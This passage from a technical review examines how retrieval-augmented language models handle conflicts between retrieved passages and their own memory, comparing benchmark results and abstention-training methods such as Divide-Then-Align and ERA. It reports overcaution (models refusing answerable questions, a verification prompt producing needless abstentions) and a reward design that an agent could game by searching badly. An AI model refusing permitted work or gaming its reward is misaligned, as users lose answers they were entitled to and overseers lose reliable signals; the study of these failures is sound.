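| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49.0% | 7.4% |
| Llama-3 | 52.9% | 4.1% |
| GPT-4o | 60.8% | 4.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6% | 5.7% |

All six models were far more likely to accept a bad document than to reject a good one. They rejected large errors more often than small ones. In one example, the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation was 30 mg, and GPT-4o answered 20 mg from memory. It changed its answer to match the document when the document gave the correct 30 mg, but also when it gave 45 mg. When the document gave 300 mg, GPT-4o went back to 20 mg. Its rough estimate of plausible doses was enough to rule out the tenfold error but not the smaller one.

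Newer models can repeat false context just as readily. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, put a false sentence before each of 450 questions, mostly about creative works. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the false answer 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. The models couldn't have answered some of these questions anyway. But in a second version, the prompt included GPT-5.5's earlier answer, and the model still adopted the false one on 98.2% of the 279 questions it had originally got right.

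These figures probably overstate how readily the models accept false statements in a real system. In the first version, the prompt was only an assertion followed by a question about it, which a model could reasonably treat as a reading exercise. When Jeripity Venkata included the model's earlier answer as its own turn in the conversation and presented the false sentence as a new source that disagreed, GPT-5.5's rate fell to 84.0% overall and to 71.0% for the best-known third of subjects.

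The instruction made an even larger difference. On 100 of the questions, all five models followed the document every time they were told to use only the document. When told to use their own knowledge because the document might contain errors, GPT-5.5 followed it 6.1% of the time, Claude 7.6% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 11.8%. Llama 4 Maverick still followed it 50.6% of the time and DeepSeek V3 70.8%.

### Asking the model to check first

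An operator might try to solve the problem by telling the model to check each passage before relying on it. *FutureBench* (Lai and Huang, 2026) tested such an instruction on 3,629 questions about dated news events, each with a true passage, a false one and one that lacked the answer. The baseline prompt told the model to use both the passage and its own knowledge and, if they disagreed, to give the answer it believed. The "Verify" prompt told it to check whether the passage was sufficient and trustworthy, to base its answer mainly on the passage if so, and to abstain if the passage failed the check.

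The table covers the 1,827 events that happened before the models' knowledge cut-offs. Each pair gives the rate under the baseline prompt and then under Verify.

| Model | Adopted the false answer from a false passage | Answered correctly with a true passage |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 79.9% → 86.8% | 77.4% → 55.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.8% → 86.8% | 82.9% → 65.0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 82.1% → 91.6% | 84.2% → 65.8% |
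| GPT-5.1 | 42.7% → 74.8% | 92.3% → 62.5% |
| o4-mini | 33.9% → 87.0% | 85.8% → 64.2% |

The Verify prompt made both results worse for every model. With true passages, nearly all the right answers that GPT-5.1 lost became abstentions. These refusals despite good evidence did not protect the model from error, since it also adopted many more false answers. On 186 questions, GPT-5.1 answered correctly with either passage under the baseline prompt, but under Verify it refused when the passage was true and repeated the passage's error when it was false.

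The likely cause is the instruction to treat the passage as the main basis. Lai and Huang tried a prompt on 902 later events that gave the passage priority without asking for a check. All five models adopted more false answers than under the baseline. Adding the check reduced adoption, though only slightly for o4-mini. The prompts also differed in wording, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of either instruction. Gemini 3 Flash wrote the passages and judged the answers, and no person checked them, though a second model agreed with 92% of a sample of its judgments.

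Models could rarely answer from memory about events after their training cut-offs, so they had little to check a passage against. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the false answer 71.6% of the time when given a false passage, and the right answer equally often when given a true one. Verify turned 243 of those false answers into abstentions, but also 290 of the right ones, so the model was no better at withholding false answers than right ones.

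Such caution is easier to justify when more of the passages are false. Verify cut Claude's false answers by 10.7 points when the passage was false, and its right answers by 15.6 points when the passage was correct. If 5% of passages are false, then in every 100 questions Verify prevents about half a false answer and loses about 15 right ones. To justify that, a false answer would have to do about 28 times as much harm as a right answer does good, which is equivalent to answering only when confidence is above about 97%. If half the passages are false, a false answer has to do only about 1.5 times as much harm.

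The objection is sound, but it doesn't justify most of the refusals in these experiments. Refusing on a true passage is reasonable if it results from a policy that screens out enough false ones. Zhou and colleagues' models refused after they were given irrelevant passages or trained on the wrong labels, and Claude's extra refusals occurred with both true and false passages. A tester can check whether a system's refusals screen out false passages by including a known proportion of them and reporting the refusal rates for true and false passages separately.

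### Follow the passage, keep the memory, or report both

A system whose memory disagrees with a passage can follow the passage, keep its own answer or tell the user about the disagreement. The first two can be compared with some simple arithmetic. Let e be the share of passages that are wrong and m the share of questions the model gets right from memory. Assume that the two kinds of error are independent and that two wrong answers never match. When the sources disagree, the passage is right with probability

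(1−e)(1−m) / [1 − m(1−e)]

and memory is right with probability

e·m / [1 − m(1−e)]

The passage is the better choice whenever passages are wrong less often than memory is (e < 1−m). The table applies the formulas to GPT-4o's accuracy without documents in *ClashEval* and to a hypothetical model with a better memory.

| Accuracy from memory | 5% of passages wrong: passage right / memory right | 20% of passages wrong: passage right / memory right |
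|---|---|---|
| 47% (GPT-4o, all subjects) | 91% / 4% | 68% / 15% |
| 58% (GPT-4o, drug doses) | 89% / 6% | 63% / 22% |
| 90% (imaginary model) | 66% / 31% | 29% / 64% |

Following the retrieved passage is a good default when the documents are well maintained and the model's own answers on the subject are unreliable, but a poor one when those answers are usually right and the documents are unvetted. Accuracy also varies from question to question, so a system would do better to use its confidence in the particular answer than an average for the subject.

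Wu and colleagues tried this by comparing the probability the model gave to its answer with and without the document, and keeping whichever answer ranked higher on its own scale. GPT-4o's overall accuracy rose from 61.5% to 75.4%. The rate of wrongly following the document fell from 30.4% to 10.7%, while the rate of wrongly keeping memory rose from 2.1% to 8.5%. (These rates are half those in the earlier table because they cover all cases where one source was right.)

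That gain depends on the test containing many false documents. At the same error rates in actual use, the correction would prevent more mistakes than it caused only if more than about a quarter of documents were wrong. With 5% wrong, it would more than double the number of times GPT-4o picked the wrong source. The result also raises a problem for the two-stage method of Zhou and colleagues, because a convincing false passage can make a model more confident, so a fall in uncertainty doesn't prove that the passage is true.

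Relying on the model's own knowledge can work well for settled facts. Lai and Huang wrote another prompt that warned of misleading passages and told the model to put its own knowledge first. For events before the training cut-offs, GPT-5.1 recovered 546 of the 552 right answers it had abandoned for false ones under the Verify prompt, and accuracy with true passages changed by less than a percentage point. The new prompt helped much less for later events, where o4-mini still adopted 75.2% of the false answers.

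The risk is greatest for facts that change, such as the number of allergens. Most of the *FutureBench* questions concern fixed events, so they don't test a model that is confident in an outdated answer. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that the strongest and most consistent sign that a passage would fail to change a model's answer was that the fact changes over time or is disputed. Questions about such facts are often the reason an operator added retrieval. *Task Matters* (2025) concludes that blindly forcing a model to rely on either the retrieved text or its own knowledge can do harm.

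Reporting the disagreement avoids some of this harm. The older model could reply, "The retrieved page lists nine allergens. I had learned eight, so the rule may have changed." The user gets the answer, the source and a reason to check it. None of the three conflict experiments has a category for such a reply, so they can't show how often models give one or whether it helps. *DRAGged into Conflicts* (2025) offers a human-annotated dataset for the related problem of conflicting search results.

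A system that reported every disagreement between the model's memory and the retrieved passage would warn users too often. If 5% of passages were wrong, GPT-4o's memory would disagree with the passage on about 56% of questions, and the passage would be right in 91% of those cases, so users would learn to ignore the warning. A memory that was right 90% of the time would disagree with the passage on only about 15% of questions, and the passage would be wrong in about a third of those cases. It therefore makes sense to mention a conflict only when the model is confident in its own answer.

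### When abstaining is still right

Abstaining can be justified even when the passage is probably right, if a mistake would do enough harm. If 5% of documents are wrong, a passage about a drug dose that contradicts GPT-4o's memory is right about 89% of the time. That is high enough to answer if a wrong answer does three times as much harm as a right one does good, which puts the threshold at 75%. It falls just short if the harm is nine times as great, which puts the threshold at 90%. Even then, a pharmacist would find the passage's figure, with its source and a warning to confirm it, more useful than a bare "I don't know". But if a program will act on the number without anyone checking it, the system should withhold it.

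Doubtful sources call for similar caution. An anonymous web page that contradicts something the model has learned well is weak grounds for an answer, and so are two undated pages that give different numbers. If the system can't choose between the two numbers, it should report what each page gives, or abstain if the user needs a single answer. But a contradiction alone doesn't justify abstaining. Shin and colleagues warn that methods designed to control risk may make a model abstain even when the retrieved evidence is strong, simply because it contradicts the model's beliefs. Their own training method measures that conflict separately.

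Abstaining need not be the system's final reply. *Toward Robust RALMs* (2024) points out that a model which recognizes that its documents lack the answer can search again or answer from memory. An internal "not in these passages" is therefore useful in the model-only cell, but telling the user the same thing would be a needless refusal. In the passages-only cell, the same judgment is wrong, and acting on it would make the system search again for an answer it already has.

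## Training a model to abstain only when both sources fail

Some models never abstain, even when they should, because their training never rewarded it. Retrieval-augmented fine-tuning (RAFT) trains a model on questions with a mix of helpful and unhelpful passages, and the target is always the right answer. Sun and colleagues started from three models of this kind. RAAT, built on LLaMA-2-7B, was trained on passages that were merely related to the question, irrelevant or false, with repeated focus on whichever kind it was handling worst. Ret-Robust, built on LLaMA-2-13B, was trained with the top search result, a low-ranked one or a random one, chosen with equal probability. ChatQA, built on LLaMA-3-8B, was trained first to follow instructions and then to answer from supplied text.

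This training improved some answers. RAAT's context utilization rate was 61.7%, compared with 49.9% for the original LLaMA-2-7B. Its denoise rate was lower, at 76.3% compared with 85.8%. RAAT and Ret-Robust abstained on none of the 3,000 test questions, even when the prompt told them how to, and ChatQA abstained on only 10.2% of the questions in the "neither" cell.

### Preferred and rejected replies

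Divide-Then-Align adds another round of training to such a model. Sun and colleagues sort the training questions into the four cells and give each question a preferred reply and one or more rejected ones. They collect the wrong answers by running the model with and without passages.

| Cell | Preferred reply | Rejected replies |
|---|---|---|
| Both | The right answer | "I don't know" |
| Model-only | The right answer | A wrong answer given with the unhelpful passages; "I don't know" |
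| Passages-only | The right answer | A wrong answer given with the passages; a wrong answer given without them; "I don't know" |
| Neither | "I don't know" | A wrong answer given with the passages; a wrong answer given without them; the right answer |

If the older model in the allergen example receives the table of nine allergens, it should learn to prefer "nine" to both "eight" and "I don't know". If it receives the page about nut allergy symptoms, it should learn to prefer "I don't know" to both "eight" and "nine".

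The training method is direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred reply more likely relative to the rejected one. Shin and colleagues, who use the same method in ERA, give its usual formula:

L_DPO = −log σ( τ · [ log(π(c) / π₀(c)) − log(π(r) / π₀(r)) ] )

c is the preferred reply and r the rejected one. π is the probability the model in training gives a reply, and π₀ is the probability from a frozen copy made before training. σ(x) is 1/(1 + e^−x), and τ sets the weight of the difference. Sun and colleagues also call their loss standard, but their printed formula leaves out the frozen copy.

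The loss depends only on the difference between the two replies, so it can fall even while the preferred reply becomes less likely. Suppose training halves the probability of the preferred reply and cuts that of the rejected reply to a hundredth of its starting value. With τ = 1, the loss drops from 0.69 to 0.02, although the model is now less likely to give the reply it was supposed to learn. Sun and colleagues noticed this tendency and added an ordinary supervised loss, which directly raises the probability of each word in the preferred reply. They also attached a small classifier that predicts the question's cell from the model's internal activity. The full objective is

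L_total = L_DPO + β · L_SFT + γ · L_class

where L_SFT is the supervised loss, L_class is the classifier's loss, β is 1.0 and γ is 0.5.

### How often to teach "I don't know"

Sun and colleagues drew 70% of their tuning examples from the "neither" cell, about twice that cell's share of the test. Raising the share from 10% to 70% improved abstention F1, but raising it further made F1 worse. The denoise rate and the context utilization rate both fell as the share rose.

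The share of "neither" questions chosen for training acts like a hidden penalty for wrong answers. The odds that a question belongs in the "neither" cell are 7 to 3 in training but about 1 to 2 in the test. A model that learned accurate odds from the training mix would overestimate them by a factor of about 4.5 on the test, so it would abstain whenever the true chance of a "neither" question exceeded about 18%, rather than 50%. Preference training doesn't produce such accurate odds, so the 18% is only a guide, but an operator whose searches rarely fail should probably use a lower share.

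The amount of data also mattered. Training on 5,000 preference examples gave good results, but 1,000 examples were far too few, and 10,000 did worse than 5,000. Sun and colleagues attribute the worse results with 10,000 to noise in the larger set, although elsewhere they say their training set had 10,000 examples.

### What each part contributes

Sun and colleagues removed one part of the method at a time and retrained RAAT. All figures are percentages.

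| Version | Accuracy | Denoise rate | Context utilization rate | Abstention recall | Abstention precision | Abstention F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 64.1 | 68.9 | 52.8 | 65.0 | 61.7 | 63.3 |
| No "neither" examples | 48.2 | 84.5 | 64.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| No model-only examples | 61.7 | 47.9 | 44.5 | 77.7 | 55.7 | 64.9 |
| No passages-only examples | 58.6 | 72.1 | 45.6 | 58.7 | 56.5 | 57.6 |
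| No "both" examples | 57.0 | 57.1 | 43.9 | 61.5 | 53.9 | 57.5 |
| No wrong answers among the rejected replies | 58.2 | 71.7 | 59.4 | 38.5 | 80.6 | 52.1 |
| No preference loss | 52.4 | 52.1 | 28.7 | 78.6 | 43.1 | 55.7 |
| No supervised loss | 37.1 | 58.9 | 45.2 | 3.5 | 76.6 | 6.7 |
| No classifier | 63.1 | 63.9 | 53.6 | 62.4 | 62.7 | 62.6 |

When trained without examples from the "neither" cell, the model never abstained. This is unsurprising, since the remaining training data included "I don't know" only as a reply to avoid.

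The supervised loss was nearly as important. Without it, the model abstained on only about 47 of the 3,000 questions, and its accuracy fell below the 46.2% that RAAT had scored before any of this training. (The paper's discussion gives a different accuracy for this version, apparently copied from another comparison.) RAAT had never produced the refusal sentence, and the preference loss, which only widened the difference in probability between two replies, may not have made that sentence likely enough for the model to write. Without the preference loss, a model trained with the supervised and classifier losses abstained far too readily, and only 43.1% of its abstentions were right.

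Removing the model-only examples produced a model much like the one Sun and colleagues had trained on the passages label alone. It abstained more, and its denoise rate fell by 21 points. But its abstention F1 was slightly better than the full method's, which is another reason not to judge a system by that score alone.

Removing the passages-only examples lowered the context utilization rate by only 7.2 points, probably because RAAT had already learned to read passages. Removing the "both" examples lowered it by 8.9 points, even though the model doesn't need the passages for those questions. In each kind of example, helpful passages are followed by an answer, so either kind may teach the model to answer when the passages are helpful.

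Including wrong answers among the rejected replies made the model more likely to abstain. Without them, the only rejected reply in the "neither" cell was the right answer, which the model would seldom have given. Training therefore did little to teach it to prefer "I don't know" to its own likely mistakes, and abstention recall fell from 65.0% to 38.5%. Sun and colleagues didn't try the opposite change, which would keep rejecting the wrong answers but not the right one. This leaves untested both their argument that rewarding unsupported right answers encourages speculation and the worry that rejecting those answers suppresses knowledge whenever a label is wrong.

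The classifier made little difference. Removing it cost 1.0 point of accuracy in a single training run, which could be chance.

### The cost of learning to abstain

The version without "neither" examples had higher denoise and context utilization rates than RAAT, so preference training can improve answers. Adding the "neither" examples to teach the model to abstain lowered the denoise rate by 15.6 points and the context utilization rate by 11.2 points.

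In the 3,000-question test, the full method gave about 190 fewer right answers than the version that never abstained, and about 890 fewer that earned no credit. More than half of its roughly 414 needless abstentions seem to have replaced wrong answers, so they do less harm than the abstention precision of 61.7% suggests.

How much this training hurts performance also depends on the starting model. On Ret-Robust, training lowered the denoise rate from 90.0% to 76.8% but raised context utilization by one point. On ChatQA, the denoise rate rose from 54.5% to 62.8% and context utilization from 46.8% to 48.9%. ChatQA had more room to improve because its denoise rate started well below the 76.0% of the original LLaMA-3-8B.

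### ERA turns evidence into belief and doubt

Ordinary preference training gives every example the same weight. Shin and colleagues argue that a model has most to learn from questions where its own beliefs conflict with a trustworthy passage, and ERA gives those questions more weight.

ERA attaches two small networks, or heads, to the language model. The first takes the model's internal activity when the prompt includes the passages, and the second when the prompt contains only the question. Each head produces one score for each cell. ERA names the cells known-gold (both), known-noisy (model-only), unknown-gold (passages-only) and unknown-noisy (neither). A function that is always positive turns each score into an amount of evidence, eₖ. The head's belief in each cell, bₖ, and its remaining uncertainty, u, are then

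S = Σ (eₖ + 1),  bₖ = eₖ / S,  u = 4 / S

The four beliefs and the uncertainty, u, always add up to 1. This separates two states that an ordinary classifier would report in the same way, as a 25% chance for each cell. With no evidence, u is 1. With nine units of evidence for each cell, the head has plenty of evidence but it supports all four cells equally, so each belief is 0.225 and u is only 0.1. During training, one loss rewards evidence for the correct cell and another penalizes evidence for the wrong ones.

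ERA next groups the cells by the quality of the passages. "Supported" means known-gold or unknown-gold, and "unsupported" means known-noisy or unknown-noisy. Adding up the beliefs in each group gives each head a supported mass and an unsupported mass. The conflict score κ multiplies the opposing masses:

κ = supported (question only) × unsupported (with passages) + unsupported (question only) × supported (with passages)

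The weight on the preference loss is

w = 1 + γ · κ · (1 − u)

where u is the uncertainty of the head that sees the passages and γ sets the strength of the effect. (This γ is unrelated to the one in Divide-Then-Align.)

Suppose the two heads produce this evidence for one question:

| Head | Known-gold | Known-noisy | Unknown-gold | Unknown-noisy | S | u |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With passages | 2 | 0 | 14 | 0 | 20 | 0.2 |
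| Question only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 10 | 0.4 |

With the passages, the supported mass is (2 + 14)/20 = 0.8 and the unsupported mass is 0. With the question alone, the supported mass is 0 and the unsupported mass is (1 + 5)/10 = 0.6. Therefore κ = 0 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. Shin and colleagues set γ to 1, which gives a weight of 1 + 0.48 × 0.8 = 1.38, so this example counts 38% more than one with no conflict. At that setting, the weight cannot exceed 2.

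The formulas use κ only in training. The language model itself writes an answer or an abstention, and ERA doesn't compare κ with a threshold to decide whether to reply.

### Does κ measure conflict?

In the worked example, the head given only the question predicts that neither source will help, while the head given the passages detects that they contain the answer. The example involves no conflict between two answers, and the same thing could happen with any obscure question for which the search retrieves good passages.

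Suppose a user asks for the number of allergens and the search returns the table of nine. One model firmly recalls "eight", and another recalls no number. Both cases belong in the unknown-gold cell, so the heads learn the same target for both. Only the first model's memory contradicts the passage, but the formula for κ doesn't compare "eight" with "nine".

Training also pushes the two heads towards agreement, because Shin and colleagues give them the same cell label for each question. If both heads learned that label perfectly, κ would be close to zero for every question, including those where the model's memory contradicts the passage. The question-only head can't learn it perfectly because it doesn't see the passages and has to guess whether the search succeeded. κ therefore probably comes closer to measuring how surprising the search result is.

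That surprise could still be useful. With 70% of the training examples in the "neither" cell, the question-only head will often predict that the passages are unhelpful. κ will then tend to be highest when the passages are helpful, and the extra weight will partly make up for the shortage of such examples. This would encourage the model to answer more often. This is only a hypothesis, and the results below support it better for one of the two models tested than for the other.

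The formula's safeguard, 1 − u, is similarly ambiguous. Shin and colleagues describe it as a reliability gate that stops the model from learning too much from noisy retrieval. But u is low whenever the head makes a confident prediction, including a confident prediction that the passages are useless.

In Shin and colleagues' own sensitivity test, the difference between the two heads' predictions was 0.039 higher for conflicting examples than for consistent ones, compared with only 0.005 higher for heads trained with an ordinary classification loss. The paper uses "conflict" for the known-noisy and unknown-gold cells, where one source has the answer and the other lacks it. The test therefore supports κ as a sign that the sources differ in usefulness, but not that they give different answers.

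A better test would use only questions from the passages-only cell, split into two groups. Without passages, the model gives the same wrong answer every time to questions in the first group, while its answers to questions in the second group vary. If κ measures conflict between answers, it should be higher for the first group.

### ERA against Divide-Then-Align

In Shin and colleagues' tests, ERA's Overall F1 was eight points higher than Divide-Then-Align's on both models.

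| Score (%) | Qwen3-8B: Divide-Then-Align | Qwen3-8B: ERA | Llama 3.1 8B: Divide-Then-Align | Llama 3.1 8B: ERA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer recall | 43.6 | 62.2 | 49.0 | 53.7 |
| Answer precision | 41.0 | 53.2 | 54.4 | 68.0 |
| Denoise rate | 38.0 | 60.6 | 51.0 | 50.4 |
| Context utilization rate | 31.9 | 45.4 | 32.2 | 36.7 |
| Abstention recall | 47.6 | 40.8 | 59.6 | 75.9 |
| Abstention precision | 56.6 | 71.5 | 48.1 | 50.6 |
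| Abstention F1 | 51.7 | 52.0 | 53.3 | 60.7 |

On Qwen3-8B, nearly all of ERA's gain over its rival came from attempting more questions and getting more of them right, while abstention F1 barely changed. On Llama 3.1 8B, ERA abstained more often than its rival and its answers were also more precise. ERA's effect on how often a model abstains is therefore hard to predict.

Divide-Then-Align may work better than this comparison suggests. Sun and colleagues applied it to models already trained to handle noisy passages, and trained for three passes through the data. In their main comparison, Shin and colleagues started from base models and described only a single pass. However, they also tried both methods on ChatQA, one of Sun and colleagues' starting models, and reported that ERA still did substantially better.

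In the ablations, removing the question-only head sharply lowered abstention F1, and replacing the κ-based weight with a simple learned one gave the worst overall balance. This suggests that both the head and the κ-based weight help, even if "conflict" is the wrong name for what they detect.

### Testing on events from the news

A model might learn the surface features of questions it should refuse, and then refuse anything unfamiliar. To test for this, Shin and colleagues built Wiki Event from the "Events" sections of Wikipedia's pages for 2010 to 2025. They collected the news articles each entry cites and had GPT-4o write factual questions with short answers. Each question comes with ten passages. One contains the answer, four are on the same topic but lack it, and five come from random articles.

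They report that with Qwen3-8B on this set, ERA had about twice the answer F1 of Divide-Then-Align and kept a high abstention F1. Divide-Then-Align had high abstention recall but answered very few questions correctly. They conclude that Divide-Then-Align had memorized refusal patterns.

That is a reasonable explanation for the difference, but Wiki Event is a weaker test of new information than intended. Shin and colleagues say it targets events after the usual knowledge cut-offs, but Qwen3-8B came out in April 2025, so it could have learned about most events from 2010 to 2024. If the events were spread evenly over the 16 years it covers, only about 4% would have happened after the model's release. A question about a 2012 election that comes with unhelpful passages may well belong in the model-only cell, so a tester would have to ask each question without passages or keep only the latest events.

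The paper also describes the unhelpful passages in two ways: as versions of the real article with key names changed (in the main text), and as passages written to leave out the answer (in the appendix). A passage with a false name tests whether the model resists misinformation, while one without the answer tests whether it recognizes that the answer is missing. A model could be good at one and poor at the other, so a single score for both would be hard to interpret.

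### Rewarding search agents by cell

Divide-Then-Align and ERA use passages fetched in advance. A search agent instead writes its own queries, reads the results and decides whether to search again. Developers often train it with reinforcement learning, which rewards it for good outcomes. *BAPO* (2026) reports that this training improves accuracy on complex questions but produces agents that almost never admit they don't know. Rewarding only right answers encourages guessing, just as scoring by accuracy does.

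One remedy is to give each of the four cells its own reward. Feng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) do this in *Trust Within?* with a method called KbPO. It assigns each question to a cell based on the quality of the retrieved text and whether the meaning of the model's answers is stable, which is a sign of what the model reliably knows. KbPO also generates new training questions near the edge of what the model knows. Feng and colleagues report that it outperformed strong baselines on ten benchmarks and reduced hallucination.

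Rewarding abstention only in the "neither" cell, where both sources fail, doesn't remove the need to penalize wrong answers. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining in the "neither" cell earns 1 point, and every other reply earns 0. To maximize its expected score, an agent should abstain only if the chance that the question is in that cell exceeds its chance of answering correctly. If those chances are 30% and 35%, it should answer, although it will be wrong 65% of the time.

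If the reward depends on what the agent found, the agent can also move an answerable question into the "neither" cell by searching badly, and then be rewarded for abstaining. A designer could prevent this by labelling each question from the best of several searches. The stability measure also needs checking, because a model that always answers "eight" is perfectly stable even if eight is wrong.

A reward at the end of a long search also gives the agent little information about which step was wrong. *KbSD* (2026) instead uses self-distillation, in which the model learns from a version of itself that has extra information, including estimates of what the model knows, an assessment of the retrieved text, and the correct answer. The training target can then be a whole course of action suited to the cell, not just a single score.

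### Better recognition or a lower threshold?

A model can raise its abstention recall simply by abstaining more often. To see whether training does more than this, a tester can compare the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstains with the share of answerable ones. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people detect faint sounds, combines the two shares into one number:

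d′ = z(abstention rate on unanswerable questions) − z(abstention rate on answerable questions)

The function z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes 1. Abstaining at random gives a d′ of 0. If a model only lowers its threshold for abstaining, both rates rise and d′ stays about the same, as long as the model's uncertainty about the two groups of questions follows bell curves of equal width. The figures below are all for versions of RAAT and are calculated from Sun and colleagues' published rates.

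| Version of RAAT | Abstained on unanswerable | Abstained on answerable | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstains when some word has a low probability | 31% | 20% | 0.4 |
| Abstains when ten answers disagree | 16% | 6% | 0.6 |
| Supervised training only | 81% | 56% | 0.7 |
| Supervised training and three worked examples in the prompt | 53% | 16% | 1.1 |
| Divide-Then-Align | 65% | 21% | 1.2 |
| Divide-Then-Align without model-only examples | 78% | 32% | 1.2 |
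| Divide-Then-Align without wrong answers among the rejected replies | 39% | 5% | 1.4 |

The model trained with Divide-Then-Align separates the two groups of questions much better than the confidence filters do, so the training seems to improve recognition. The last three rows differ mainly in how readily the model abstains. The gap between 1.2 and 1.4 is too small to rank these rows, given the single training runs and the assumption about bell curves.

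The prompt matters nearly as much as the preference training. Adding three worked examples to the prompt cut the supervised model's needless abstentions from 56% to 16% and raised its accuracy from 52.2% to 59.7%, without changing its weights. Divide-Then-Align raised accuracy by only another 4.4 points. The supervised model therefore already had some ability to recognize gaps, which the examples helped it use.

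By the same calculation, ERA did better than Divide-Then-Align in Shin and colleagues' tests. On Qwen3-8B, d′ was about 1.3 with ERA and about 1.0 with Divide-Then-Align. On Llama 3.1 8B, it was about 1.2 with ERA and about 0.9 with Divide-Then-Align.

It is less certain how well this ability carries over to new material. After training on the three general datasets, Sun and colleagues' model needlessly abstained on about 43% of the answerable questions in HotpotQA. After training on HotpotQA itself, it did so on about 14%. It abstained correctly at a similar rate in both cases.

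### Two trained families on the Minecraft test

Thakur and colleagues tested three models that other teams had trained to abstain, and compared each with the Qwen2.5 model it came from. Two were trained with Trust-Align, the passages-only method. The third, Abstain-R1, was trained by reinforcement learning, without retrieved passages, to say "I don't know" and name the missing information. All the figures are for one search. The attempt rates for the original Qwen2.5 models under the standard prompt are calculated from their accuracy scores.

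| Model | Prompt | Correct abstention | Answerable questions attempted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Standard | 35.7% | 98% | 1.6 |
| Trust-Align 3B | Standard | 89.3% | 43.6% | 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Standard | 57.0% | 96% | 1.9 |
| Trust-Align 7B | Standard | 89.7% | 42.7% | 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Abstain-R1's | 75.7% | 75.9% | 1.4 |
| Abstain-R1 3B | Abstain-R1's | 87.7% | 73.1% | 1.8 |

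Trust-Align made the 3-billion-parameter model abstain correctly far more often, but the model also declined more than half of the questions it could have answered, and its overall accuracy fell from 49.1% to 22.7%. It was only slightly more likely to decline hard questions than easy ones. The untrained model averaged 43.2% accuracy on the questions that Trust-Align 3B declined, not far below its overall average. On the questions they attempted, the Trust-Align models were about as accurate as the untrained ones.

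By this measure, Trust-Align made the models worse at separating the two groups of questions. This result is tentative, because the untrained models declined so few answerable questions that a handful of different replies would noticeably change their d′. Trust-Align trains models to rely only on the passages, while *DeclineCraft*'s scoring accepts either source. That mismatch can explain only a small part of the refusals, since the search usually found the intended passage.

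Abstain-R1 gives a cleaner comparison, because Thakur and colleagues also ran the untrained model with Abstain-R1's prompt. The prompt alone raised correct abstention from 35.7% to 75.7% and lowered the attempt rate by about 22 points. Training raised correct abstention another 12 points and lowered the attempt rate by only 2.8 points. With 300 unanswerable questions, a 12-point gain is unlikely to be due to chance. Training therefore seems to have improved recognition, although most of the change came from the prompt.

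Thakur and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning moves the three models along a trade-off between abstaining and attempting rather than beyond it. Their trade-off line consists of the best results from 40 other configurations, many of them using much larger models. Abstain-R1 lies on that line, whereas Qwen2.5-3B with the standard prompt is far below it. Qwen2.5-3B abstained correctly on 35.7% of the unanswerable questions, while Gemma 4 26B with thinking, at about the same attempt rate, did so on 73.7%. A small model that reaches the line has improved relative to larger ones, even if it doesn't surpass them. Gemini 2.5 Flash, without thinking or special abstention training, matched Abstain-R1's rate of correct abstention and attempted 78.7% of the answerable questions.

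Thakur and colleagues didn't test Divide-Then-Align or ERA, the two methods here that train a model to answer when either source is sufficient. A fair test would give the trained and untrained models the same prompts, ranging from permissive to strict, and compare how often each model correctly abstains when their rates of needless refusal are equal.
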